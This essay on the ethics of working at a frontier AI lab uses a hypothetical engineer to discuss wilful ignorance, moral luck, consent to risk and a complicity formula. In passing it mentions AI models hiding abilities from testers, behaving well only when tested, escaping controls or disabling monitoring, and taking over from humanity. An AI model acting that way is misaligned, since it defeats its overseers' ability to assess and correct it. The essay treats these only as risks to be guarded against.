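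The legal philosopher Alexander Sarch argues in *Criminally Ignorant* (2019) that choosing ignorance is sometimes, but not always, as bad as knowing. A person who suspects the truth and acts anyway is already reckless. If she has also neglected a duty to find out, she is to blame for that too, and if the neglect is serious enough, the two faults together are as bad as acting with knowledge. Justice Kennedy, the only dissenter in the fryer case, also questioned whether a defence lawyer who avoids learning that his client is lying is as culpable as one who knowingly helps him to lie.

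The lawyer has a respectable reason not to ask, because his client is entitled to a defence, but Lena is leaving the report unopened only to protect herself. She would have a better reason if the laboratory had restricted the report to prevent theft, because she would then be following a sensible rule and could still ask the testers whether there was anything she should know. Although a court has to infer people's reasons from what they did, Lena either knows hers or can find out by asking herself whether she would have opened the report if she had expected good news.

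### Experiments on chosen ignorance

Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang (2007) tested whether people avoid such knowledge when it is free. One player chose between option A, which gave her $6 and a stranger $1, and option B, which gave them $5 each. When players could see all the payoffs, 74% chose B.

In a second version, A still paid the player $6 and B still paid her $5, but she couldn't see what the stranger would get. The stranger's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, and if they were swapped, A was better for both of them. The player could click a button to find out for free, but 44% didn't. Among players for whom the hidden payments were the same as in the first version, only 38% chose B. It seems that many people who would give up a dollar to avoid treating someone unfairly will choose not to find out whether they are doing so.

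Only 19 people made the choice in the first version and 32 in the second, but researchers have since repeated the experiment many times. Linh Vu and her co-authors combined the results in *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. They found that 40% of people avoided the information, and that generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid it than when experimenters told them the consequences. People who chose to find out were about 7 percentage points more likely to be generous than people who were told without asking, so those who ask are partly those who would have been generous anyway.

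If the 40% who didn't look account for the entire 15.6-point fall, roughly two in five of them would have been generous had they known, and the rest would have taken the extra dollar anyway. This arithmetic is crude, but the difference matters for blame. Choosing not to look caused the harm if the person would otherwise have stopped. If she would have gone ahead regardless, it only spared her discomfort, so her ignorance does little to excuse her.

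These players risked a few dollars of a stranger's money, and nobody's career depended on the answer. Larger stakes might make people more willing to look. But an engineer who opens an alarming report may then have to raise it with her manager, which is harder than clicking a button, so she has more reason not to open it. The experiments suggest an easy remedy. A laboratory would probably change more behaviour by sending every engineer half a page of test results than by leaving the full report for anyone who wished to find it.

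### Reaching the conclusion one wanted

Lena could read every report and still not learn much from them. In *motivated reasoning*, a person's wishes steer her reasoning towards a particular conclusion. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people can't simply believe whatever they like. They need a justification that would persuade a reasonable observer, so they search their memory and the evidence for one in a biased way. Intelligence may not protect people from this, because intelligent people are better at finding justifications.

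Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) showed that a person's role can affect her judgement. They gave pairs of people the same file on a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, and had one bargain for the injured rider and the other for the driver. When people learned their roles before reading the file, 28% of the pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned them afterwards. An engineer who first studies the arguments about AI risk after joining a laboratory is in a similar position to the people who knew their roles before they read the file.

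The psychologist Albert Bandura studied how people with ordinary moral standards violate them without feeling guilty. He called this *moral disengagement* and listed eight ways of doing it. People can justify an act by a worthy purpose, give it a harmless name or compare it with something worse. At Lena's laboratory, staff might say that they are keeping the technology out of worse hands, call a model's escape from its controls an "out-of-scope event", or point to a rival that tests less. People can also say that someone in authority is responsible, as Lena can by pointing to the chief, or spread the responsibility so widely that nobody has much of it, as she can by pointing to 1,999 colleagues. They may ignore or play down the consequences. They may also think of the victims as less than human, or blame them for what happens, for instance because the public kept buying subscriptions.

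Bandura's list is useful for noticing such habits but not for refuting anyone. The chief does decide what to release, and the rival may be worse. Lena should be suspicious if she makes one of these remarks before checking whether it is true, or moves on to another whenever someone answers the last.

### Technical fascination

The appeal of a technical problem can also lead researchers to put off thinking about consequences, even without greed or fear. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, described this motive in April 1954, when a board of the US Atomic Energy Commission was deciding whether he could keep his security clearance. In 1949 he and his fellow advisers had recommended against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. The design available then looked clumsy and might not have worked. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a much better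 one in 1951, and Oppenheimer's opposition faded. Asked about this, he told the board that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", and that people argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. He added that it had been the same with the atomic bomb.

People often quote this as a confession. It may have been one, but Oppenheimer was also defending himself before a board that might treat moral opposition to the hydrogen bomb as disloyalty, so a technical explanation for his change of mind was safer. Other evidence suggests that curiosity was a common motive. Joseph Rotblat recalled that it was the reason his colleagues most often gave for staying on the project.

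According to Raffi Khatchadourian's New Yorker article *The Doomsday Invention*, Geoffrey Hinton said at a Royal Society meeting in London in 2015 that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. Someone asked why he was doing the research. He replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". At the time, he didn't expect machines to match human intelligence before 2070.

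Geoffrey Hinton had left Google by May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. He said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. The newspaper reported that when people asked how he could work on something so dangerous, he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark that when you see something technically sweet, you go ahead and do it, but that he had stopped saying this.

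Of Hinton's two answers, curiosity explains why a person does the work, while replaceability is meant to excuse it. Neither bears on how dangerous the work is. Curiosity affects what researchers know mainly by delaying the question, since the researchers Oppenheimer described don't ask what the thing will do until they have built it. An engineer who works this way may overlook facts about the danger without deliberately avoiding them, because she is busy with more interesting ones.

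### What an AI researcher can still claim not to know

In 2015 a researcher could fairly say that few colleagues took the risk of extinction seriously, but she can't say so now. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences and journals four times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the group's 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), AI Impacts asked 1,321 of them how likely it is that AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%.

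AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median had doubled to 10% and the mean had risen to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

These figures are better evidence of what researchers believe than of how large the risk is. Portfolio notes that only about 10% of the nearly 20,000 people invited replied, and that staff at frontier laboratories were probably under-represented because their employers now publish less. The wording of questions also greatly affected the answers. Researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. The survey can't fully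 explain the gap. In a much smaller poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026, 48.5% expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be good, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. A person can give extinction a 10% chance and still think a good outcome much more likely.

Some laboratories now also acknowledge the risk when they address investors. In the prospectus for its share offering, published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic states that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* quotes the company as writing that people have raised this concern "both within our organization" and outside it. The company also says that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly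 than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

A prospectus lists risks without giving their probability, and companies have a legal interest in leaving nothing out. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings, on how common long lists are. A warning in such a list is therefore weaker evidence than the same words from an engineer with nothing to sell. The blogger thezvi, by contrast, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays it down. But whether the filing overstates or understates the danger hardly matters for judging what people know. Someone who works at a company that has published this warning can dispute it, but she can't say she never encountered the idea.

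She can still truthfully say that nobody knows how large the risk is. Some of this ignorance isn't anyone's choice. In a draft of the prospectus described in the Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic says that its models' possible awareness of being tested is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". An engineer who can't find out what a model would do when nobody is watching isn't willfully blind, but she knows that she can't find out. If she helps release the model anyway, she is knowingly taking a risk and has to show that it was reasonable.

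Lena could accept all of this and keep her 1% estimate for her own laboratory's project, but she would need a reason for the number. If she lowered her colleagues' 10% because she assumed her employer was safer than the others, she should check whether its testing supports that assumption.

### Reasons for staying

Many people work on AI even though they think the danger is real, and some have explained why. In autumn 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes several. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI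 development needs real government oversight. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, invites viewers to be suspicious of what she says about marketing, because a laboratory pays her.

Other reasons concern the company more than the individual. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, says that senior people at the laboratories see themselves as the good side and believe that stopping would make matters worse, though this is his account of their thinking (Yeni Akit, *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı*). Samuel Marks, who works on AI oversight at Anthropic, said in a personal capacity that commercial pressure was one reason companies keep going (City AM, *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks that companies exaggerate how much they depend on one another and that any of them could stop on its own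 (SMARTmania).

The interviews can't show how common any of these reasons is. Palisade found people through its own contacts, and says that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview and that safety teams are over-represented. An engineer who makes models more capable, as Lena does, can't simply give Nanda's reason. She would have to explain how cheaper training makes anyone safer, perhaps because her laboratory spends the savings on testing, which she could check by asking to see the budget.

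### Motives and truth

Lena's salary gives her a motive to think her work is safe, but this doesn't show it is unsafe. A surgeon's income also gives her a motive to believe in surgery, yet patients with appendicitis should still let her operate. Someone who dismisses Lena's 1% estimate because she owns shares hasn't addressed what the model can do.

Critics have motives too. Someone who gave up a well-paid job because the laboratory was dangerous would find it painful to decide later that it was safe. Safety organisations raise money from people who are worried, and journalists get more readers for stories about extinction than for stories about modest technical improvements. A company can even gain from warnings about its own product, because they make the technology sound powerful and therefore worth investing in. Alex Turner, who resigned from Google DeepMind, told an interviewer that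 being famous doesn't make someone right about AI, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World*. He was criticising a famous sceptic, but the point applies equally to famous people who agree with him.

If Lena can check a test herself, it makes no difference who ran it. When she has to rely on someone's word, motives matter, and she should give more weight to people who stand to lose by what they say, such as a tester who delays her own team's release. Lena can also use motives to decide where to look hardest for mistakes. In her own case, that means the arguments that allow her to keep her job.

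### Checks a person can run

The most useful check is to write down in advance what would change one's mind, because a bad result is much easier to explain away once it has arrived. Lena might write that she will stop improving training if the laboratory releases a model it last tested before the final month of training, or if her chief releases a model after testers report that it hid an ability from them. "If things get bad" is too vague, because things can get bad too slowly for her to notice. She should date the note and give a copy to a friend outside the company. The note should also say what would make her less worried, such as two years of tests that outsiders had repeated and confirmed. If she can't think of anything, her fear may be as poorly supported as she suspects her chief's confidence is.

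Lena can also ask whether she would believe an engineer at a rival laboratory who said that he stayed because he was more careful than his replacement would be. If she wouldn't, she needs some evidence about herself that he couldn't give about himself. Her good intentions don't count, because he has those too.

As a third check, she could list the things at work she would rather not look at, such as an unopened report, a colleague who resigned and whom she hasn't called, or how much the laboratory spends on testing. She could look into one a week, starting with the one she most wants to put off.

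## Blame for a risk that may never come about

By Lena's own estimate, there is a 99% chance that the disaster never happens. Suppose that in another possible world, an engineer named Nora writes the same code for the same kind of chief and also puts the risk at 1%. AI systems then take control of Nora's world and leave alive a few million people who can never again decide anything important. Nothing of the sort happens in Lena's world, and she eventually retires. The survivors will probably blame Nora. It is harder to say whether Lena, who did exactly the same thing, deserves as much blame.

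### Four kinds of luck

Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams made this problem famous in 1976 under the name *moral luck*. According to Nagel's definition, quoted in Introduction to Ethics' *Responsibility and Moral Luck*, moral luck occurs when a significant aspect of what someone does depends on factors beyond his control and we judge him for it anyway. Luck here means only a lack of control, so even a very likely event can be a matter of luck.

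Nagel identified four kinds of luck, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* lists as resultant, circumstantial, constitutive and causal. Resultant luck is luck in how things turn out, which is the only difference between Lena and Nora. Circumstantial luck concerns the choices a person happens to face. Lena's friend Tomas would have taken a job like hers, but he couldn't get a visa. Constitutive luck concerns a person's character, such as Lena's curiosity, which she didn't choose. Causal luck concerns the earlier events, many of them before her birth, that shaped what she decided.

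Most people believe we are to blame only for what we control. Nagel worried that if we applied this principle consistently, we could blame people for hardly anything.

### Whether results add to blame

Arnold and Brian both drive home drunk and run a red light. No one is in Arnold's way, but Brian kills a pedestrian. Enoch and Marmor, in *The Case Against Moral Luck*, argue that the two men are equally to blame. They accept that Brian's drive was the worse event, but an event can be worse without anyone being more to blame, as when one earthquake kills more people than another. They also accept that Brian killed someone and Arnold didn't, but a person can be to blame for an act under one description and not under another. If the pedestrian had been about to discover a cure for AIDS, Brian would have prevented the cure, but we wouldn't blame him for the millions of deaths it would have averted.

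Their main argument is that how much blame a person deserves is a separate question from how others should react to her. There may be good reasons to punish Brian more severely, such as deterrence, that have nothing to do with what he deserves. His crash is also some evidence that he drove more recklessly than Arnold. The survivors in Nora's world could likewise suspect that she had been careless with her 1%. Their suspicion would be sensible but wrong, since we have stipulated that she reasoned exactly as Lena did.

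In *Taking Luck Seriously* (2002), Michael Zimmerman reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing how much a person is to blame from how many things she is to blame for. Nora is to blame for a takeover and Lena isn't, so Nora is to blame for more things, but she is no more blameworthy than Lena.

Williams described a feeling, which he called *agent-regret*, that seems to count against this. A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own will feel something that a bystander doesn't, however sorry the bystander is, and we would think badly of a driver who didn't feel it. Enoch and Marmor reply that such feelings often come from a reasonable doubt about whether one could have done more. They imagine someone who must pull one of two identical handles, only one of which will save a hundred people. She guesses wrong, and the people die. Enoch and Marmor see nothing odd in calling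 her irrational if she reproaches herself, because she knows that she could not have chosen better.

This seems a little harsh on her. Most of us would find it strange if she felt exactly as a spectator did. But we can't infer from agent-regret that Nora is more to blame than Lena, because the lorry driver ought to feel it too, and he isn't to blame at all. Nora will have a much worse life than Lena and should feel worse about her work, but she hasn't behaved any worse.

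The better argument for letting luck in results affect blame is that it is hard to reject only one kind of luck. If Lena's good fortune doesn't reduce her blame because she had no control over it, then Tomas's visa shouldn't reduce his. Zimmerman accepts this and thinks someone like Tomas can be as blameworthy as Lena, even though he has done nothing to be blamed for. A great many people would then be as blameworthy as accomplices because of jobs they would have taken but never had. Enoch and Marmor answer that we can never be as sure of what Tomas would have done as we are of what Lena did. That is true, but it doesn't settle what he would deserve if we were sure.

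David Lewis's *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* draws a more useful distinction, between luck that affects only the result of an act and luck that affects how people act. Two people who take aim have acted alike even if only one hits, whereas two people act differently when only one of them is tempted. On this view, Lena and Nora are equally to blame, and Tomas is not to blame because he never put anyone in danger. A strict believer in the control principle will object that Tomas had no more control over his visa than Lena had over the outcome. That is true, so anyone who sides with Lewis has to weaken the principle and judge people by what they do with the choices they get.

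### Why the law punishes failure less

Most legal systems punish murder more severely than attempted murder, even when the attempt failed by pure chance. Lewis asks what could justify this and imagines two gunmen, Dee and Dum, who are equally malicious and expose their victims to equal risks, but only Dee hits his victim. Dum deserves punishment as much as Dee does, and the public has as much reason to fear him. Punishing Dee more doesn't deter successful attempts in particular, because nobody who tries to kill separately chooses whether to succeed. Success is some evidence of a more determined attempt, but Lewis thinks it is far too unreliable to justify such different sentences.

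Lewis then offers a justification of his own, which he doesn't quite believe. He imagines courts that sentence everyone who attempts murder to draw straws. A man who exposed his victim to an 80% risk of death would draw from eight short straws and two long ones. He would die if he drew a short one, and otherwise serve a brief prison sentence. The court could replace the straws with a re-enactment of the crime, in which he dies if the person standing in for the victim dies. But the original crime is already a perfect re-enactment of itself, so the court could simply give him the heavier sentence if his victim died and the lighter one if not. This is how the law treated Dee and Dum, so perhaps it gives all attempters the same punishment, a risk of the heavier sentence. Lewis suspects that such a lottery is unjust, but admits that he can't explain why.

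In *Luck Between Morality, Law, and Justice*, Enoch argues more directly that if there is no moral luck, there should be no legal luck either. Whoever is right about murder, the lottery can't work for Lena's chief. He would lose only if his model killed everyone, and then no court would exist to sentence him. A law meant to deter him would have to penalise the danger itself, as drunk-driving law already does with Arnold.

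### Whether it is wrong to expose people to danger

If blame doesn't depend on results, Lena must be to blame for something other than harm. Lewis suggests that this might be endangering others when he remarks that Dee violated his victim's rights not to be harmed and not to be endangered, while Dum violated only the second.

It isn't obvious that people have a right not to be endangered. Suppose a stranger points a revolver with one bullet in its hundred chambers at a sleeping man and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and the stranger leaves. The man never finds out and his life is unaffected, so it is difficult to say what he has lost. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek answers that exposing someone to risk takes away safe options. Traps laid beside a path restrict where a walker can safely go, even if she never leaves the path. AI that could end humanity would leave people no safe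 option at all.

A simpler reason is that a rule against causing harm does little to help someone who can't tell which of her acts will cause it. The stranger has to decide whether to pull the trigger before he knows where the bullet is. If he acts wrongly only when the gun fires, then 99 times in 100 he has no duty to leave the man alone.

People endanger one another all the time. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that even crossing a street has a tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. He wouldn't object to an AI model with a 10⁻³⁰ probability of ending civilisation. A right not to be endangered must therefore allow exceptions, which are usually justified on the grounds that the people exposed have agreed or that they benefit.

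Häggström, a mathematician, introduces the issue of consent with the example of a taxi driver who reaches a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks his passengers, a family, whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing them all. They would be foolish to agree, but if they were all adults and agreed, he would at least not wrong them. A laboratory, by contrast, has sought consent from hardly any of the eight billion people it may endanger.

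Asking the people at risk for their consent isn't straightforward. If everyone had a veto, nobody could build a railway. But the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström quotes, denies that anything less counts as informed consent, since it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström would settle for democratic consent, given by well-informed voters in elections where AI risk was a central issue. This would be a great improvement, though an American election would leave out most of the people in danger. It is also doubtful whether a majority has the right to accept a 1% chance of death on behalf of the minority.

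Hansson has suggested elsewhere that a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Driving is an example, because most people endangered by cars also depend on them. AI could work in the same way for some people. Someone with a 10% chance of dying soon from a disease that only a new model could cure would gain from accepting a 1% risk. A healthy child has much less to gain and more years to lose. Even the sick person might do better with a cure that came two years later from a more careful laboratory. A risk that benefits people still requires their consent when they can be asked, as in the case of the patient who refused a transfusion.

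Some people would accept a fairly large risk for the benefits. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson used the term *Faust parameter* for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept for the sake of AI, and put his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 of them. Real releases aren't independent, because engineers learn from one model about the next, but the models also become more capable. Lena's 1% covers her laboratory's whole project. If the laboratory plans ten equally dangerous models, she should object to any release with a risk much higher than 0.1%.

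### The bomb and the atmosphere

In 1942 a small group of physicists in Berkeley discussed whether an atomic bomb could destroy all life on Earth. Edward Teller had pointed out that the heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release more heat, igniting the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer took the matter to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, who would later lead the theoretical division at Los Alamos, did some calculations and found the idea incredibly unlikely. He recalled this in a 1991 interview with Horgan, included in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015).

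Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the detailed argument in a report dated 1946. A fire in the air can spread only if the reactions release energy faster than the hot air radiates it away. They compared the two rates and, wherever they lacked measurements, assumed the most dangerous value. Even so, the air lost energy faster than the reactions released it at every temperature. The margin became worryingly small at extreme temperatures, but reaching those would have taken bombs far bigger than any then under consideration. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but added that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments made further work "highly desirable".

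The figure of three in a million comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, she wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, that Compton hadn't seen the calculations, and that ignition was never a matter of probabilities because it was impossible. But soon after the war he had told a Senate committee only that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time.

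If Buck was right, Compton was willing to accept about 7,000 expected deaths, given the 2.3 billion people then alive. Lena's 1% is more than 3,000 times his limit. It would be odd to excuse Compton because the real risk was zero, since on Buck's account he didn't know that. Lewis notes that "amount of risk" can mean an objective chance, what it is reasonable to believe on a person's evidence, or what the person actually believes. The person's evidence seems to matter most for blame. Bethe had done the calculations, and he told Horgan that at the test he worried only that the bomb's initiator might fail. He had no reason to blame himself on this point. Someone who had only heard Enrico Fermi jokingly taking bets on the end of the world, and who carried on without asking anyone about it, would have been reckless, although he too endangered nobody in this way. Similarly, if it turns out that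 AI could never have replaced humanity, Lena will have been lucky, but that won't show that she was right to go ahead.

Häggström compares the test with OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI stated in its technical report that the model was probably not yet capable of replicating itself and gathering resources, and that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". He finds this eerily similar to the last sentence of the physicists' report, and notes that both projects went ahead regardless. The similar wording is weak evidence, since scientists often end papers by calling for further research. He also writes as if the 1946 report came before the July 1945 test, though by Bethe's account Konopinski had settled the question by the time of the test.

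The AI companies have weaker evidence of safety than the physicists had. The physicists knew how a fire in the air would have to spread and could rule it out even under pessimistic assumptions. Testers of an AI model can try only some of the situations it will meet, and, as Häggström stresses, a capable model might behave well because it is being tested. William Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, says he could imagine accepting the Trinity test because the evidence against ignition was overwhelming. The physicist Max Tegmark has urged AI companies to make a calculation like Compton's before they release very powerful systems, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). He put the probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat at 90%. But Konopinski could calculate how fast hot air loses energy, while nobody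 has an equation for what a model will do once people can no longer correct it. Tegmark's 90% and Lena's 1% are both judgements, and the gap between them is a reason to do more work before a release.

### Judging before the outcome

People usually wait to see what happened before they blame anyone. If everyone died, no one could hold an inquiry, and Lena would not be alive to feel agent-regret. In Nora's world some people survive and can blame her, but they no longer control the courts. A society that judged its engineers only by results would therefore acquit all of them, because it could hold them to account only before the disaster happened.

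Ten releases without a catastrophe are weak evidence in a laboratory's defence, because no one would survive to read the record of a laboratory that had ended the world. Near misses are more informative because people live to report them. If a model disables its monitoring and an engineer happens to notice in time, the laboratory should investigate as thoroughly as if she had noticed too late.

Colleagues who judge Lena beforehand are judging her work on a release that exposed people to danger last spring, not blaming her for a takeover that hasn't happened. They can ask today what she knew at the time, who had agreed to the risk and what the people exposed to it stood to gain. They would have to ask Nora the same questions, and they would get the same answers.

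## Comparing degrees of complicity between jobs

Lena was one of many people who contributed to last spring's release. A safety researcher tested the model, a recruiter hired many of the people who built it, and a university scientist had published one of the methods they used. If the release wrongly exposed people to danger and all four have a case to answer, they probably still aren't equally to blame. Lepora and Goodin, who treat knowing contribution as the minimum for complicity, also propose a way to compare people who meet it. They grade each person on several dimensions and combine the grades in a formula.

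### What makes one contribution greater than another

In their book *On complicity and compromise*, Lepora and Goodin start with how *essential* a contribution is. It is definitely essential if every way the wrong could happen requires it, and potentially essential if only some do. For example, if a firing squad's four bullets reach the victim's heart at the same moment, no single marksman made a difference, because the other three bullets would have killed the victim anyway. But each shot was potentially essential, because the other three guns might have jammed.

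*Centrality* turns this into a matter of degree. To estimate it, one lists the ways in which the wrong might come about, weights each by its probability, and works out what proportion of the total needs the contribution. Suppose the laboratory could arrive at a dangerous model by training more efficiently, by buying more chips or by collecting better data, with probabilities in the ratio 40 to 35 to 25. If only the first route needs Lena's methods, their centrality is

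40 ÷ (40 + 35 + 25) = 0.4.

If there was a 90% chance that someone else would have devised the same methods, this falls to 0.04. Lepora and Goodin insist on making the estimate before the event, so a method that the laboratory later shelves counts as much as one it uses, provided the two looked equally promising at the time.

*Proximity* is how close a contribution is to the danger in the chain of causes. The more accidents and other people's choices lie between Lena's work and the danger, the less certain it is that her work will lead there, and the less responsible she is. But a remote contribution can also be *irreversible*. The university scientist can't take back a paper that everyone has read, whereas the laboratory can stop using Lena's methods. An early act of this kind may lock in what follows, so it can have more influence than its distance from the danger suggests.

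Timing also matters, though later help can still count. A manager who congratulates his team on a reckless release didn't cause that release, but he may help to cause the next one. Lepora and Goodin's précis in the Journal of Medical Ethics, also called *On complicity and compromise*, adds frequency as a factor. Most jobs consist of giving the same help repeatedly, so a recruiter who fills 40 posts a year contributes more than one who fills a single vacancy.

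A person's degree of complicity also depends on their part in the planning. The book describes two scientists who work on a nuclear bomb. One helps draw up the plan, and the other does a technical job to someone else's specification, purely for the pay. Both are complicit in producing the bomb, but the first is a *plan-maker* and the second is a *plan-taker*, even if nobody could build the bomb without him.

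Plan-takers also differ in whether they adopt the plan or merely accept it. Someone who adopts it watches what colleagues are doing and adjusts her own work so that the plan succeeds. Someone who merely accepts it follows it, and may keep following it even when she can see that it will fail. If Lena stays late to fix another team's code because the training run would otherwise miss its date, she has adopted the plan. This makes a helpful colleague more complicit than a lazy one, which is a little uncomfortable, but whether helping is good depends on the project.

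The last dimension is how far the person shares the principal's purpose. *The Tortured Patient* (Lepora and Millum 2011), an article on doctors and torture, adapts Bernard Williams's example of George, a chemist offered a weapons job. In this version, George takes the job as a last resort to pay his bills, while Henry takes it because he wants chemical warfare to be more effective. They do the same work, but there is something morally better about what George does. Few people have such simple motives, so Lepora and Goodin treat shared purpose as a matter of degree. Lena, for example, might share some of her chief's eagerness to press ahead but still act mainly for her salary.

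### The formula

Lepora and Goodin hold that the blame for an act of complicity depends on how bad the principal wrong is, how responsible the person is for contributing, how much she contributes, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. The summary *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the formula in symbols:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

*CB* is complicit blameworthiness. It is *pro tanto*, meaning that it leaves out any good that might justify the act. The other terms are:

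- *BF*, the badness factor: how morally bad the principal wrong is.
- *RF*, the responsibility factor: whether the person acted voluntarily, and whether she knew, or could and should have known, that she was contributing and that what she contributed to was wrong. If any of these conditions fails completely, RF is zero.
- *CF*, the contribution factor: centrality, proximity, reversibility, timing, planning role and responsiveness taken together.
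- *SP*, shared purpose: how many of the wrongdoer's purposes she shares, how strongly, and how far they guide what she does.

The précis and the summary both include proximity and reversibility as factors in contribution, but the précis lists frequency where the summary lists timing. The difference hardly matters in practice, because anyone scoring a job can include both frequency and timing.

RF multiplies both halves of the formula, so someone forced to help scores zero, however useful her help was. Someone who doesn't share the wrongdoer's purpose at all can still score highly through the first half. BF measures how bad the wrong is, regardless of how much the wrongdoer is to blame. Lepora and Goodin's *On complicity and compromise* illustrates the difference with a case in which Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman. Jim does the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame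 because Jim acts under duress.

### Four people with invented scores

Suppose the safety researcher is called Ines, the recruiter Paul and the university scientist Marta. The principal wrong is the release, which gets 10 for badness. Responsibility and contribution run from 0 to 1. Shared purpose runs from 0 to 10 and measures how much each person wants the laboratory to press ahead at the present level of risk. The people and the numbers are invented. The numbers are not adjusted for replaceability, which would lower everyone's contribution, though not equally.

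Lena heard the chief's speech and knows what her methods do, so she gets 0.9 for responsibility. Her contribution is 0.5, slightly above her centrality, because her methods go into every training run. She gets 1 for shared purpose because she enjoys being ahead of the rival laboratories.

Ines understands the danger better than anyone and gets the full 1.0 for responsibility. Her contribution is only 0.3, assuming the laboratory would release its models on schedule even without her tests. She would like the laboratory to slow down, so her shared purpose is 0.

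Paul also heard the speech but is not in a good position to judge the danger, so he gets 0.6 for responsibility. His work is far removed from any release, but he does it often, so he gets 0.3 for contribution. He thinks the chief is right to press ahead and tells candidates this, so he gets a 4.

Marta has never met the chief. She knew that frontier laboratories would read her paper and that some of them took large risks, and that knowledge scores 0.3. Her contribution scores 0.6, the highest of the four, because several routes to a dangerous model depend on her method and she can't withdraw it. She doesn't share the purpose.

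| Person | RF | CF | SP | (RF × 10 × CF) + (RF × SP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena, engineer | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 + 0.9 = 5.4 |
| Paul, recruiter | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4 | 1.8 + 2.4 = 4.2 |
| Ines, safety researcher | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 3.0 + 0 = 3.0 |
| Marta, university scientist | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.8 + 0 = 1.8 |

Now suppose the laboratory's largest customers refuse to buy any model without a test report from Ines's team. Most routes to a release then need her work, so her contribution might be 0.6 instead of 0.3. This doubles her total to 6.0 and moves her from third place to first. She passes Paul when her contribution exceeds 0.42, and Lena when it exceeds 0.54.

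People at the laboratory could easily argue about Ines without noticing that they disagree about this one score. Some admire the safety team and think it restrains the laboratory, while others despise it and think it helps sell the product. They could check whether the laboratory has ever released a model without a report, and whether a bad report has ever stopped a release. The answers wouldn't settle whether she should stay, because the formula counts only the help she gives to the wrong, and her tests may also prevent harm.

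### Why the totals measure nothing

Lepora and Goodin offer the formula as a "decision heuristic", an aid to thinking through a decision. A score of 5.4 is not a measured quantity of blame, because badness has no unit and no instrument measures shared purpose. Even the order of the four people depends on arbitrary choices. If shared purpose were scored from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 10, everyone's score on it would double. Paul's total would be 6.6 and Lena's 6.3, so Paul would rank as the most to blame, although nobody had done or thought anything different.

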